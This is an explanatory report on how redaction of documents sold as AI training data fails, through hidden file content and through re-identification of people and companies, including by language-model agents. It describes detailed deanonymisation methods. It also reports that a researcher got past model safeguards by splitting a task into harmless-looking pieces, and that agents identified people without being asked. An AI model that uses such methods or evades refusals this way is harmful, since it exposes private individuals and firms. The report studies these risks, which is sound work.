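Measuring recall requires knowing what should have been redacted, and for quasi-identifiers there may be several right answers. If a court judgment gives a man's birth year, job and home town, hiding any two might be enough to protect his identity. For this reason, *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a collection of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, keeps each annotator's choices separate.

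Twelve law students at the University of Oslo marked up the cases. They trained by annotating the same cases and comparing their results. For each case, they received the name of one person to protect and corrected a draft marked up by software. They classed each detail as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave. They also reviewed some of each other's work, searching the web if they doubted that a person was well enough hidden. The cases averaged roughly 1,400 words and took about 22 minutes each.

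The students masked 68 percent of the details on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between students, so a fairly strict student might hide 76 percent and a fairly lenient one 60 percent. Different students agreed on how to class the same passage in 67 percent of cases. After correcting for chance agreement, the score was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing.

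Of the 4,299 disagreements, 4,062 were about whether a detail was a quasi-identifier or safe to leave, and organisations and dates caused about half of these. The other 237 were about whether a detail identified the person directly or only in combination with others, and both students would have masked it either way. No student marked as safe a passage that another had marked as a direct identifier. The count covers only passages that both students marked, so one of them could still have overlooked a name, but it suggests that trained people rarely disagree about names.

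Company files consist largely of the kind of detail the students argued about. Whether to hide Brindle's region, its revenue or the month it lost a customer depends on what outsiders could look up, and two careful analysts could easily disagree about that. Masking such details, known as quasi-identifiers, also hides less than masking a direct identifier such as a name. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a small language model guess the masked words in 127 of the court judgments, using related legal documents and summaries. The strongest set-up of this kind restored 16 percent of the quasi-identifiers exactly, but under 7 percent of the direct identifiers.

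### The same document, redacted differently

Government declassification reviewers work under formal secrecy rules, but they also reach different answers about the same page. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified US records, has collected examples. In one, the same official reviewed an early White House email twice within weeks and reached different answers. Both times, the official classified the deletions as Secret, the level for information whose release would cause "serious damage" to national security. Another example is a memo on whether the killings in Rwanda were genocide. Over 12 years, four reviewers reached different conclusions about how much of it they could safely release. In 2010, reviewers released a directive on US strategy toward the Soviet Union in full, but the 2016 release was heavily redacted. Unredacted (2014), the Archive's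 blog, reproduces a single page as it appeared in three releases.

According to History News Network's *Redactions*, the Archive has published hundreds of examples. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the Archive campaigns against excessive secrecy and picks striking cases. Many also show reviewers hiding too much, the opposite of the MIT doctors' mistake. Some differences reflect policy, and History Lab's *How The Declassification Engine Caught America's Most Redacted* notes that agencies disagree about what is most sensitive. Policy is a less likely explanation for the email, since the same person handled it both times.

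When reviewers redact copies of a document differently, readers can combine the copies to recover hidden text. An article in Nautilus shows a document released in 1989 and again in 1998 with different parts blacked out. It also describes the Declassification Engine, software that can merge such copies. Poynter reports that one of the engine's tools looks for another version in which the hidden passage is readable. The project Counting to Infinity has used this method on the released files about Jeffrey Epstein and, by its own count, has recovered more than 5,600 redacted passages.

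Small differences between two redactions of the same text can expose what each one hides. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* gives an example in which two annotators mark what to hide in a short text about an invented British researcher who has brought a case against Sweden. Both hide his name, the case number and the date. One also hides "British", and the other hides "Kingdom of Sweden" and "researcher". Either version might be adequate alone, but anyone who has both can read all three of those details. The same problem arises with work samples when two former colleagues sell the same memo, or when one contributor sells the drafts along with the final version and redacts each by eye.

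### How contributors compare with the people in these studies

We found no published study that measures how well contributors to AI training data redact their own files. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses health care, legal documents, call centres, education and finance separately, which gives an idea of where researchers have looked. The clinical and legal results are the closest substitutes, but contributors could do better or worse than those results suggest.

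The main reason to expect contributors to do better is that they know their own documents. The MIT doctors were reading about strangers and had to guess whether an odd abbreviation was a drug or a hospital. The analyst knows that "BFF" is Brindle Frozen Foods and that "the Tuesday call" was with its owner. A contributor selling one memo also doesn't tire from reading 80,000 words in an afternoon, and can search a typed file for each name. But familiarity may also lead contributors to miss a client's nickname, just as authors often overlook their own typing errors because they read what they meant to write.

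The reasons to expect contributors to do worse seem stronger. The Oslo students trained together, and the MIT doctors had definitions, examples and a bonus for accuracy. A contributor typically has a paragraph of instructions and earns more by hurrying. At the students' pace, a 500-word page would take nearly eight minutes, which a flat fee per page discourages. A contributor could reasonably go faster, because the students were also classifying every detail. The MIT doctors would finish the same page in under two minutes, but they missed a fifth of what they were looking for.

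The best results in these studies came from teams. The single-reader results apply to a contributor working alone, and in the two clinical experiments single readers found between 63 and 96 percent of the sensitive text.

The hardest difference to allow for is in what reviewers are looking for. Doctors can easily recognise a phone number, but even in hospitals a fixed list of identifiers leaves gaps. Neamatullah and colleagues give the example of a note recording that a tornado destroyed a patient's trailer the night before Christmas. Nothing in the sentence is on the list, so a reviewer who leaves it in isn't scored as missing anything, but a news search might identify the patient. Business documents are full of such sentences, so recall of 0.95 on names and dates is weak evidence of how much of the pricing memo's warning on frozen stock a contributor would recognise as secret.

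A vendor could cheaply measure some of what reviewers miss by planting known secrets of several kinds in invented memos, paying contributors the usual rate to redact them, and counting the secrets that remain. This test would be biased because contributors would be redacting documents they did not write, without the advantage of knowing the client. To correct for that, the vendor could have each contributor write the memo from a brief that states which facts are confidential, then redact it a few weeks later without the brief.

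## When deleted content stays in the file

Even if the analyst finds every sensitive passage in the Brindle pricing memo, the passages can still reach the vendor, because most office files store more than they show on screen. Programs keep the extra material so that people can undo an edit, see who made it or recalculate a total. If the analyst hides a passage instead of deleting it, or deletes it in a program that keeps old versions, the passage can remain in the file, and rereading the finished memo will not reveal it.

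### Black boxes in PDFs

A PDF page is largely a list of drawing instructions. One instruction might print "Brindle Frozen Foods", and a later one might draw a black rectangle over it. The page looks redacted, but the name is still in the file, and a reader can often select and copy it. Programs that extract text from PDFs often read the printing instructions and ignore the rectangle, so a developer could train a model on the hidden name even if nobody at the vendor or the lab saw it.

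For *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (Freedom to Tinker, 2011), Timothy B. Lee searched 1.8 million US court documents for redaction rectangles. About 2,000 had them, and 194 of those, roughly one in ten, still had text underneath. About 3,500 others had strings of Xs in place of the sensitive text, which is safer. The one-in-ten figure is rough because the documents were not a random sample and Lee's software could not detect failures in scanned paper.

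About 130 of the 194 appeared to come from commercial lawsuits in which companies had tried to hide sales figures or product information. That share is surprisingly large, because Lee's follow-up, *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (Princeton CITP, 2011), found trade secrets in only 419 of 6,208 redacted documents, against 4,315 with Social Security numbers. The two counts may not cover the same documents, but commercial redactions seem to have failed more often than the rest. This may be because typing Xs over a nine-digit number is easier than typing them over a table of sales.

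Lee worried less about the trade secrets because their release typically harms only the party that failed to redact them. Releasing a contributor's files can also harm others.

In *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022), Bland, Iyer and Levchenko searched roughly 10 million court documents and found 710 with copyable text under a box, including many whole paragraphs. That is about one document in 14,000, but most court filings contain nothing to redact, so Lee's figure of one in ten is a better guide to how often drawing a box fails. The researchers also tested 11 redaction tools that they found through ordinary web searches, and two left the full text in place. A contributor looking for a free tool would probably have found the same tools.

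A PDF can also contain its own earlier versions. Wyatt (2025) explains in *A case study in PDF forensics* that some programs save an edit by adding it to the end of the file and leaving the original content in place. The safest remedy for both problems is to replace the sensitive text with filler in the original Word document and then export a new PDF.

### What the width of a gap reveals

A good redaction tool deletes the text but usually leaves a gap as wide as the missing words. In most fonts an "m" is wider than an "l", so a reader with a list of candidate names can rule out those that don't fit. When Microsoft Word saves a PDF, it makes tiny adjustments to the spacing along each line based on the letters that came before. If somebody redacts the PDF afterwards, the remaining adjustments still reflect the deleted letters, which gives the reader a second clue.

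Bland and colleagues simulated redactions to find out how often a guess based on these clues would be right. The table shows some of their results for 10-point Times New Roman.

| Redacted item | Correct guesses from width alone | Correct guesses with Word's spacing (2007–2016 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Country name, from 566 candidates | 77% | 94% |
| US surname, from 151,671 candidates, all equally likely | Under 1% | 11% |
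| US surname, with common names more likely | 28% | 59% |

The length of the candidate list matters a lot. A rival who knows that the pricing memo is about a frozen-food distributor in one region might have only a few dozen candidates, so the first row is the closest comparison. Prices and revenue figures are safer, because in most fonts all digits are the same width. A box over "3.00" might show that the number has three digits but not which ones.

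The method did much worse on real documents. Bland and colleagues applied it to 769 redacted names in US government documents that still had Word's spacing, using a list of about seven million names. It narrowed only three of the redactions to a single name. For more than half, no name on the list fitted.

The width of the gap left by a deleted name is a clue to that name, and turning the page into an image makes the clue less precise but doesn't remove it. In one test, 235,560 names produced 2,017 different gap widths, and about 252 after conversion at 300 dots per inch, a common scanning resolution. Replacing the name with "Company A" before exporting the PDF works better because it leaves no gap.

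### Word and PowerPoint files

A modern Word document is a bundle of smaller files that hold the text, the comments and a record of who wrote it. If the analyst deletes "Brindle" with Track Changes on, Word marks the name as deleted but keeps it so that a colleague can reject the change. Hiding the markup leaves the name in the file. The file's properties usually include the names of the author and the last person to save it, and sometimes the employer's name.

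PowerPoint files also keep speaker notes, hidden slides and anything dragged off the edge of a slide. Both programs normally keep the whole picture after a crop so that the user can undo it. A screenshot cropped to show only a chart may still include the client's name. Pasting a chart from Excel can embed the entire workbook in the file.

To clean a Word file, the analyst has to accept the tracked changes, delete the comments and run Document Inspector, a built-in tool that finds and removes much of the hidden material. Removing the cropped areas of images takes a separate command, and pasting a chart as a picture keeps its workbook out of the file. These steps are easy, but they can remove material the buyer wants. Handshake asked Roscoe for drafts with the editor's markup, and a contributor who leaves the markup in has to check every deleted phrase and comment for secrets.

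### Spreadsheets

Excel stores a formula with its latest result. A cell might show 2.75 while its formula refers to another workbook in a folder called "Brindle". Excel can also save the values it last read from that workbook. Hidden rows, columns and sheets stay in the file in full, and a macro can hide a sheet so that it does not appear in the Unhide menu.

PivotTables, which summarise long lists of records, are easier to overlook. By default, Excel saves a copy of the underlying records with the table so that the user can rearrange it quickly. If the analyst deletes a sheet listing 400 borrowers but keeps a PivotTable of average margins by region, all 400 records may still be in the file.

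Pasting only the visible values into a new workbook removes nearly all of this leftover content, but it also removes the formulas, which are much of what the buyer is paying for. To keep the formulas, the analyst must check every formula, link and hidden sheet, which takes far longer.

### Code repositories

Most programmers track changes to their code with Git, which keeps every saved version of a project. If a programmer deletes a database password today, yesterday's version still contains it. Each saved version also records its author's name and email address.

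A contributor can copy the current files into a new repository without the history, or use a tool that rewrites the history. Neither method changes copies other people have already made. The owner of a leaked password should also cancel it, but a former employee usually can't do that without telling the employer what happened. As with tracked changes, the history may be part of what the buyer wants, because it shows how programmers found and fixed their mistakes.

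### The FTC cases

Failed redactions exposed companies' figures in two large cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. The first was its 2023 challenge to Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Someone had inked over figures in a Sony document, apparently with a marker, but they were still legible after scanning. PC Gamer's *Sony's advanced black marker technology fails to stop super sleuths* reported that two games had cost $212 million and $220 million to make. TheWrap's *Sony Court Documents Reveal PlayStation Game Budgets That Exceed $200 Million Each* blamed Sony, but a correction by The Verge, quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security's *Redacting Documents with a Black Sharpie Doesn’t Work* (2023), said it was unclear who had redacted the document. The redactor had chosen the right figures, so the failure was purely technical.

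Three months later, Microsoft's plans for its games and consoles appeared on the court's website. In an order quoted in Techdirt's *Leaker Of Those FTC Microsoft Documents Revealed*, the judge wrote that Microsoft had supplied the link to the exhibits. Pure Xbox's *FTC Denies Involvement In Huge Xbox Leak, Blames Microsoft Instead* (2023) cited a journalist's finding that one of the documents had sensitive attachments. This failure is harder to classify because someone may have overlooked the attachments, but they were easy to overlook inside another document.

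In the FTC's 2025 case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, Meta emailed reporters an 88-page PDF of its opening slides. The redactions were shapes layered over text that remained in the file, according to Daring Fireball's *Meta Botches Redaction of Slides in Antitrust Trial* (2025). One covered an Apple figure showing that 88 percent of US iPhone owners had used its Messages app in the past week. Although 9to5Mac did not find the number very interesting, Apple's lawyer called the error "egregious" and suggested that Apple might not be able to trust Meta with internal information again. Meta blamed a "technical deficiency" and asked recipients to destroy their copies, as Combs (2025) reported in *Meta trial*.

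Like a contributor's files, Meta's slides contained other companies' secrets. The Verge's *Google, Apple, and Snap aren’t happy about Meta’s poorly-redacted slides* reported that Snap's lawyer wondered whether Meta would have been more careful with its own.

Lawyers were still making such mistakes in 2026. *Dangers of digital redaction in the age of AI* (Gardner, 2026) describes an Australian case in which Timothy Yeates, who represented himself, read hidden text in the other side's files. The other side's lawyers claimed that the text was privileged and asked the court to halt the case permanently, arguing that they could no longer get a fair trial.

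### The Epstein files

The US Justice Department made both kinds of mistake when it released more than three million pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In December 2025, the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* reported that the newspaper's journalists had uncovered hidden text by copying and pasting it. Wyatt, of the PDF Association, an industry body, traced the examples he checked to older court papers that the department had already published. He found no recoverable text under the boxes in the 4,085 PDFs released on December 19, although some contained a leftover record of the software that had processed them.

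The largest batch, released on January 30, 2026, had worse problems. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026), in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*, described redactions that readers could undo with a double click and email addresses that were legible under thin lines. Many of the errors journalists described were text that reviewers had simply failed to redact. For example, ABC57's *Epstein victims’ lawyers ask judges to force takedown of released files* mentioned an email that allegedly listed 32 underage victims, 31 of them by name. DW (*Epstein files*, 2026) found a transcript in which reviewers had hidden a woman's name until the last page, but left it visible there when a lawyer thanked her.

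The department blamed "technical or human error", without giving figures for each. It had used 500 reviewers and estimated that 0.1 percent of released pages exposed victims. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) calculated that this would be more than 3,000 pages. The deputy attorney general put the rate at 0.001 percent, or about 30 pages, which is hard to reconcile with the department's withdrawal of several thousand documents. Even a low error rate exposed many people. A Wall Street Journal review, republished in To Vima's *Epstein files release exposes names of at least 43 victims*, counted 43 exposed victims, and the victims' lawyers put the number at nearly 100. A House committee presumed in its report that the speed of the review caused the errors, according to Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

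Withdrawing the files did not undo the damage, because a public archive had already copied them. DW found that more than 500,000 files had disappeared from the department's site by mid-February. By comparing the archived files with those still on the site, DW could also see which ones the department had since redacted further.

### Who would have to apply the remedy

File-level errors are arguably preventable, because each has a known fix. Lee wrote that correct redaction "is not difficult", although it takes knowledge and care. The December Epstein files support this view, since one process handled thousands of PDFs without leaving text under the boxes. The department's failures in January were harder to prevent, because no file setting helps when a reviewer misses a name.

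However, the people who made these mistakes were mostly professionals with legal duties and a lot to lose. A contributor working alone may never have heard of a PivotTable cache. The surest fix for a PDF also requires the original Word file, which a former employee may not have. Converting everything to images would remove tracked changes, formulas and version history, but this is often not an option. OpenAI, for example, wanted the actual document, spreadsheet or repository.

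Buyers could do much of this work instead. Lee recommended that courts automatically scan filings for text hidden under boxes, and Bland and colleagues built software that finds and removes it. A vendor could similarly scan for tracked changes, hidden sheets and passwords. The vendors' published criteria do not mention such a scan, although their internal software may do some of it. The scan should run on the contributor's computer before the upload, so that hidden content never reaches the vendor.

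## Identifying the people and companies in a redacted document

Suppose the analyst has removed every name and account number from the credit memo on Brindle, and the file has no text under its boxes and no hidden sheets. The memo still contains quasi-identifiers, including the region, the revenue and the month the largest customer left. To identify Brindle from these, a rival lender needs a list of companies and enough details to rule out all the others on it.

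### Counting clues in bits

In information theory, bits measure how much a detail narrows down the candidates. A detail that fits half of the candidates carries one bit, one that fits a quarter carries two, and one that fits a fraction *p* carries log₂(1/*p*). Singling out one candidate among *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits, which is 33 bits for everyone alive and 13 for a list of 8,192 companies.

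An analyst redacting a memo about one company on such a list might remove its name but keep its sector, region, revenue band and the year it made an acquisition.

| Detail left in the memo | Share of companies that fit | Bits | Companies remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 8,192 |
| Sector | 1 in 16 | 4 | 512 |
| Region | 1 in 8 | 3 | 64 |
| Revenue band | 1 in 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Year of an acquisition | 1 in 4 | 2 | 1 |

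Few analysts would call any of these details secret, yet together they leave about one candidate.

Adding up bits in this way assumes that the details are independent, so that one company in eight is in the right region whatever its sector. Real details are correlated, which can hurt or help the rival. If half of all seafood processors are in one coastal region, then learning that a seafood processor is there gives the rival one bit instead of three, and four companies remain at the end. But a seafood processor in a landlocked region is so unusual that its sector and region together may give the rival far more than seven bits.

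The figure of one remaining company is also an average. The memo's real subject certainly fits the description, and on average one of the other 8,191 companies fits it by chance. The chance that none of them does is only 37 percent, so with exactly 13 bits the rival will usually find at least two companies and be unable to tell them apart. One more detail that fits one company in eight raises the chance of a single match to 88 percent. Exact figures add bits quickly, since far fewer companies fit "$41 million" than fit a broad revenue band. A rival may not need a single match, because it could check a shortlist of four companies by telephone.

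### Where the matching list comes from

To use these details, the rival needs a list that matches them to names. Public records provide one for many companies. Listed companies publish their accounts and announce acquisitions. The UK and many other countries require private companies to file accounts on a public register. Most private companies in the United States don't publish theirs, so the rival would have to rely on trade newspapers, commercial databases and court records. American lenders that take security over a borrower's assets also normally file a public notice naming both parties.

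The vendor knows which analyst supplied the memo, and so would anyone who stole the vendor's records. Either could look up the analyst's LinkedIn page, which typically gives employer, city and dates of employment, and narrow the possible borrowers from the whole market to those of one bank office. If that office had 256 borrowers, singling one out would take eight bits of information instead of 13.

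Searchers can also build the list as they go. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories with ID numbers in place of names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 40 of these histories to an AI agent (a language model that can take a series of actions) with web access. The agent inferred each user's likely job, location and interests, then looked for people who fitted. The researchers confirmed ten identities against public evidence. In some cases the agent had matched company web domains, licences or business searches to public registries. The team chose the 40 histories from about 1.6 million because the searches in them kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so one in four is not a typical success rate.

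### The founding studies

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used US census data to show that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population, a finding cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). She had also found the Massachusetts governor's medical record in a supposedly anonymous release by comparing it with a voter list, which gave the same three details next to each name.

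The share is so high because there are far more combinations of sex and birth date than residents in a typical ZIP code. Two sexes and 80 years of birth dates make 58,400 combinations. In a ZIP code of 8,000 people spread evenly across them, a given resident has about an 87 percent chance of being the only one with their combination. This closely matches Sweeney's figure partly by luck, because real ZIP codes vary widely in size.

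Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that people's tastes, like demographic details, can identify them. Netflix had published subscribers' film ratings without their names for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared these ratings with public film reviews on IMDb. Their method gave more weight to rarely rated films, which provide more bits of identifying information, and allowed for errors in ratings and dates. It named a match only when the best candidate scored well above the next.

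Ko and colleagues re-ran the attack on three random samples of 1,000 subscribers. The attacker knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings. They shifted about half of these ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks, as if the attacker had misremembered them. They then compared the original method, run with two different tolerances for date error, with AI agents given only general instructions in plain English.

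| Ratings the attacker knew | Original method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Two half-remembered ratings were therefore usually enough to pick one person out of 1,000, which takes about ten bits of information. Netflix's release covered far more people, so a real attacker would have needed to know more. Claude's result with two ratings varied widely between samples, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare. Movements can also identify people. Lermen and colleagues cite a study of mobile phone data in which four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of people.

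One objection to these studies is that most released datasets cover only a sample of the population. A person who looks unique in the sample may share the same details with someone outside it, just as a second company may fit the redacted memo. In 2019 Luc Rocher and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates, from the sample alone, how likely a match is to be the right person. They concluded that sampling gives little protection once a dataset holds more than a modest number of demographic details about each person.

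### The case that the risk is overstated

Khaled El Emam, a specialist in health data, and colleagues reviewed the published re-identification attacks in 2011 and found the evidence weaker than commonly believed. Most of the successful attacks were on data that nobody had de-identified to a recognised standard, and many of the datasets were small. High success rates in such studies are therefore weak evidence of how well attacks would work on records that a hospital has de-identified properly.

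A US government test supports this view. Researchers tried to identify the people in about 15,000 health records prepared to the legal standard and succeeded with very few. The standard works largely by removing bits of identifying information. Replacing a full birth date with the year removes about 8.5 bits. In the imaginary ZIP code of 8,000 people, a resident who was almost certainly unique by birth date and sex would then share a birth year and sex with about 50 others. The standard also makes locations less precise, which makes that group even larger.

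The two sides were partly measuring different things. Sweeney counted the people an attacker could single out with a complete and accurate list of names. The government test counted the people a team could name using the available lists, which have gaps and mistakes. The government's figure is a better guide to what an ordinary attacker would achieve, while Sweeney's shows what could happen as the lists improve.

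Neither result is very reassuring for work samples. The health records were tables with a limited set of fields, and their preparers had followed a detailed rule. A credit memo is mostly free text, and no equivalent rule requires the analyst to replace "lost its largest customer in March" with something vaguer. Both results also date from a time when an attacker needed either structured data or many hours of skilled investigation.

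### What language models changed

A language model can read a document, pick out the telling details, search for people or companies that fit, and compare the candidates. A good investigator could always do this, but it now costs very little.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI. Of these, 125 were with scientists, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one model to find the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work. A second model then searched the web for matching publications. It rated seven matches as high confidence, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a match to a paper with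 several authors only narrows the interviewee down to a team.

Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Buyers of work samples can't give that reply, because the bank and Brindle haven't agreed to anything and redaction is the main protection they have.

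Lermen and colleagues attacked 33 of the same interviews, then ran a larger test on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers and had AI agents search the web for each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. In a second experiment, they looked for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each account, a search program shortlisted the 100 accounts most similar to each profile, and stronger models chose one of them or gave no answer.

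In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether redaction would have helped the interviewees. They repeated the interview attack on all 1,250 transcripts and verified an identification in 53. They then redacted those 53 with Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for detecting and replacing names and similar identifiers, and attacked them again with three different models.

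| Study | Whom the attacker tried to identify | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviewed scientists | 6 | 1 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviewed scientists | 9 | 2 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users, by web search | 226 | 25 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 987 people, among 89,000 accounts | 45% | 1 in 100 guesses |
| Li and colleagues | 53 interviewees already known to be identifiable, after Presidio | 26 to 40 | Not counted |

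The high rates come from samples that favour the attacker. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying hard to hide, and the last row covers only interviews whose subjects the attack had already identified. Only 4 percent of all 1,250 interviews were identifiable. Nobody asked the interviewees whether the matches were right. Li and colleagues counted a success if the right person appeared anywhere in the model's list of candidates, which raises the reported success rate.

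Even so, the results weaken one of the buyers' better arguments, that no stranger would bother to puzzle over one dull memo among thousands. An attacker could try 1,000 memos from a published test set for $1,000 to $4,000, or $1 to $4 each, and look only at the confident matches. A success rate of 4 percent would still expose about 40 clients. The researchers used models from 2025 and early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

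In an experiment by Charpentier and Lison, a model restored few of the masked details in European court judgments. The researchers improved its results by starting with the words the model predicted with most confidence, because each restored detail is a clue to the next, and by combining guesses made in several orders. When they gave the model access to the original judgments, it restored 57 percent of the masked details. Somebody with a copy of the bank's own files would be in a similar position. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles.

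AI agents can also identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave agents an anonymised file and a second source that included names, and asked for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous person to a name in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers asked for the identity outright, GPT-5 found it in 19 of 20. The agents were given the matching source, which makes the task much easier than searching the web. But a grader who asks an AI assistant to compare a memo with public industry data could still learn the client's name without asking for it.

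### False matches

An attacker's guesses are less reliable when the right answer may not be on the list at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of guesses that are correct. Let π be the share of targets who are on the attacker's list. Of those targets, the attacker names a share *T* correctly and a share *M* wrongly. For targets who are not on the list, the attacker wrongly names somebody in a share *F* of cases. Then

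share correct = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

If *T* is 50 percent and *M* and *F* are both 2 percent, 96 percent of the attacker's guesses are right when every target is on the list, 71 percent when one in ten is, and 20 percent when one in a hundred is. Brindle is privately owned, so a rival who checks the credit memo against a list of publicly traded companies won't find it, and any name the search produces will be wrong.

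An attacker can reduce this problem by answering only when very sure. From a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 was on the list, their method could identify about 9 percent of the targets who were on it, with nine in ten of its guesses correct.

Wrong guesses also do harm. If the rival decides that the memo is about a different distributor, lenders may come to think that this unrelated company has lost its largest customer. Neither the company nor the analyst would be likely to learn why.

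### Why fifty files are easier to identify than one

The bits of identifying information in linked files add up. Suppose Handshake buys a case about the company in the first example. A memo in the case gives the sector and region, which leaves 64 candidates. A spreadsheet shows revenue, which leaves four. An email mentions last year's acquisition, which leaves about one. A slide gives the number of warehouses, and if one company in eight has that number, the company is probably the only match. A contributor who checked each file separately would have approved all four files.

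Later files add less new information because they repeat earlier details, and the fiftieth may add none. But a full case, from the first request to the final deliverable, also contains a timeline, and a reader can compare its dates with press releases and court filings.

Lermen and colleagues tested how much extra material helps in matching accounts, using 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a large general forum and smaller specialist ones. They treated each user's posts in the two places as belonging to separate people and tried to match them using only the films and the user's opinions of them. With nine in ten of their guesses correct, they matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

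Extra details also make up for false ones. In the Netflix experiment, GPT-5 and the original method both found about 99 percent of subscribers from eight ratings, although roughly half of the ratings and nearly all of the dates were slightly wrong. Rounding Brindle's revenue and shifting a few dates by a week gives a single memo some protection, but it protects a case of fifty files much less.

The contributor could hide that the files concern the same client by calling it "Company A" in one file and "Company B" in the next. This helps only if the files share no distinctive figure, and it breaks the link between the request, the drafts and the result, which is what Handshake is paying for. The vendor may also hold files on the same company from other contributors, which a reader can combine with these.

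### From people to companies

Much of this also applies to companies, which are in some ways easier to identify than people. There are far fewer companies, so it takes fewer bits of information to single one out. Companies also publish much more about themselves than most people do, and an exact sales figure can be almost as distinctive as a name.

The most direct evidence comes from finance researchers. When they test whether a language model can predict share prices or credit ratings from old documents, they hide company names to stop the model from recognising the company and recalling what happened next. Several teams have checked whether this works.

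- Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, masked the names of companies and people in 327 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. A freely available model with 27 billion parameters still gave the exact stock ticker for 66 percent of them.
- Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, replaced names, numbers, dates and places in earnings calls with labels. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, still named 67 percent of the companies.
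- *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) describes a test on 400 masked summaries of news about large US companies. Commercial models picked the right company from four of similar size in the same sector 62 to 74 percent of the time, against 28 percent for a guess based only on how often each company was in the news. The summaries kept figures for revenue and earnings, as a careful analyst might if asked to remove only names.

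The last result is less striking than it looks, because choosing among four companies takes only two bits of information. The first two are harder to dismiss, because the model had to produce the name without a list. The model that Efe and colleagues used may have seen some of the calls in training and recognised the text. This is less likely to explain Wu and colleagues' results, because their main sample dates from after their model's knowledge cutoff.

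Rewriting the text works much better than masking names. Wu and colleagues also had a model mask each transcript, check whether it could still name the company, and paraphrase the transcript if it could, for up to three rounds. Identification fell to 9 percent. In an abstract published by the Universidad de Chile, William Mullins of UC San Diego describes a similar procedure on more than 500,000 financial news articles, after which models recognised the companies no better than chance. News articles are usually much shorter than earnings calls, which may help explain the difference.

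Rewriting the calls modestly reduced the accuracy of a model's predictions. Wu and colleagues had a model estimate from the text of each call the chance that the company's credit rating would fall. The same rise in that estimate was associated with a 6.1 percentage point increase in the probability of a downgrade when the model used the original text, and 4.9 points when it used the rewritten text. Simply masking names and numbers did no better, at 4.7 points, although it left most of the companies recognisable. Restoring numbers and the names of companies and people recovered the most accuracy.

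People working without language models have also identified companies from public records. Researchers at the University of Zurich collected 122,218 rulings of the Swiss Supreme Court, along with other decisions and data from the federal health office. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, they identified the drug companies and medicines in 84 percent of the judgments in under an hour. That share covers only appeals over the prices of medicines, where there are few possible companies and the health office publishes much of the matching data, as Kettiger (2022) explains in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*.

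These companies were all large, listed or closely regulated, and the documents were all public. Brindle is none of these, and a bank's internal memo is not public. Models seem to do better with well-known companies. Efe and colleagues found that their model recognised 71 percent of the ordinary companies in their sample but 57 percent of those that later had to correct their accounts, and they suggest that how well known the companies were may explain the gap. A private distributor with $41 million in sales may barely appear in a model's training data, so an attacker would have to find it by searching. But an internal memo contains more candid and exact details than an earnings call, and a competitor in the same region may need only one of them to identify the company.

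Researchers do not seem to have published a test of whether private companies can be identified from real internal documents after redaction. The owners of such documents have little reason to release them for an experiment, and anyone who bought them would face the same doubts about permission as the vendors do. The risk to a company like Brindle could therefore be higher or lower than the high identification rates for listed companies, which are a poor estimate of it.

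## What automated redaction tools add

Redaction software treats the last page of a file the same way as the first and finds every copy of a name it recognises, while a tired reviewer often misses some. But someone must first specify what is sensitive, through rules, training examples or written instructions, and nobody has a complete list of a bank's secrets. Current tools are fairly good at removing names and account numbers but much worse at removing the surrounding business information.

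### How the tools work

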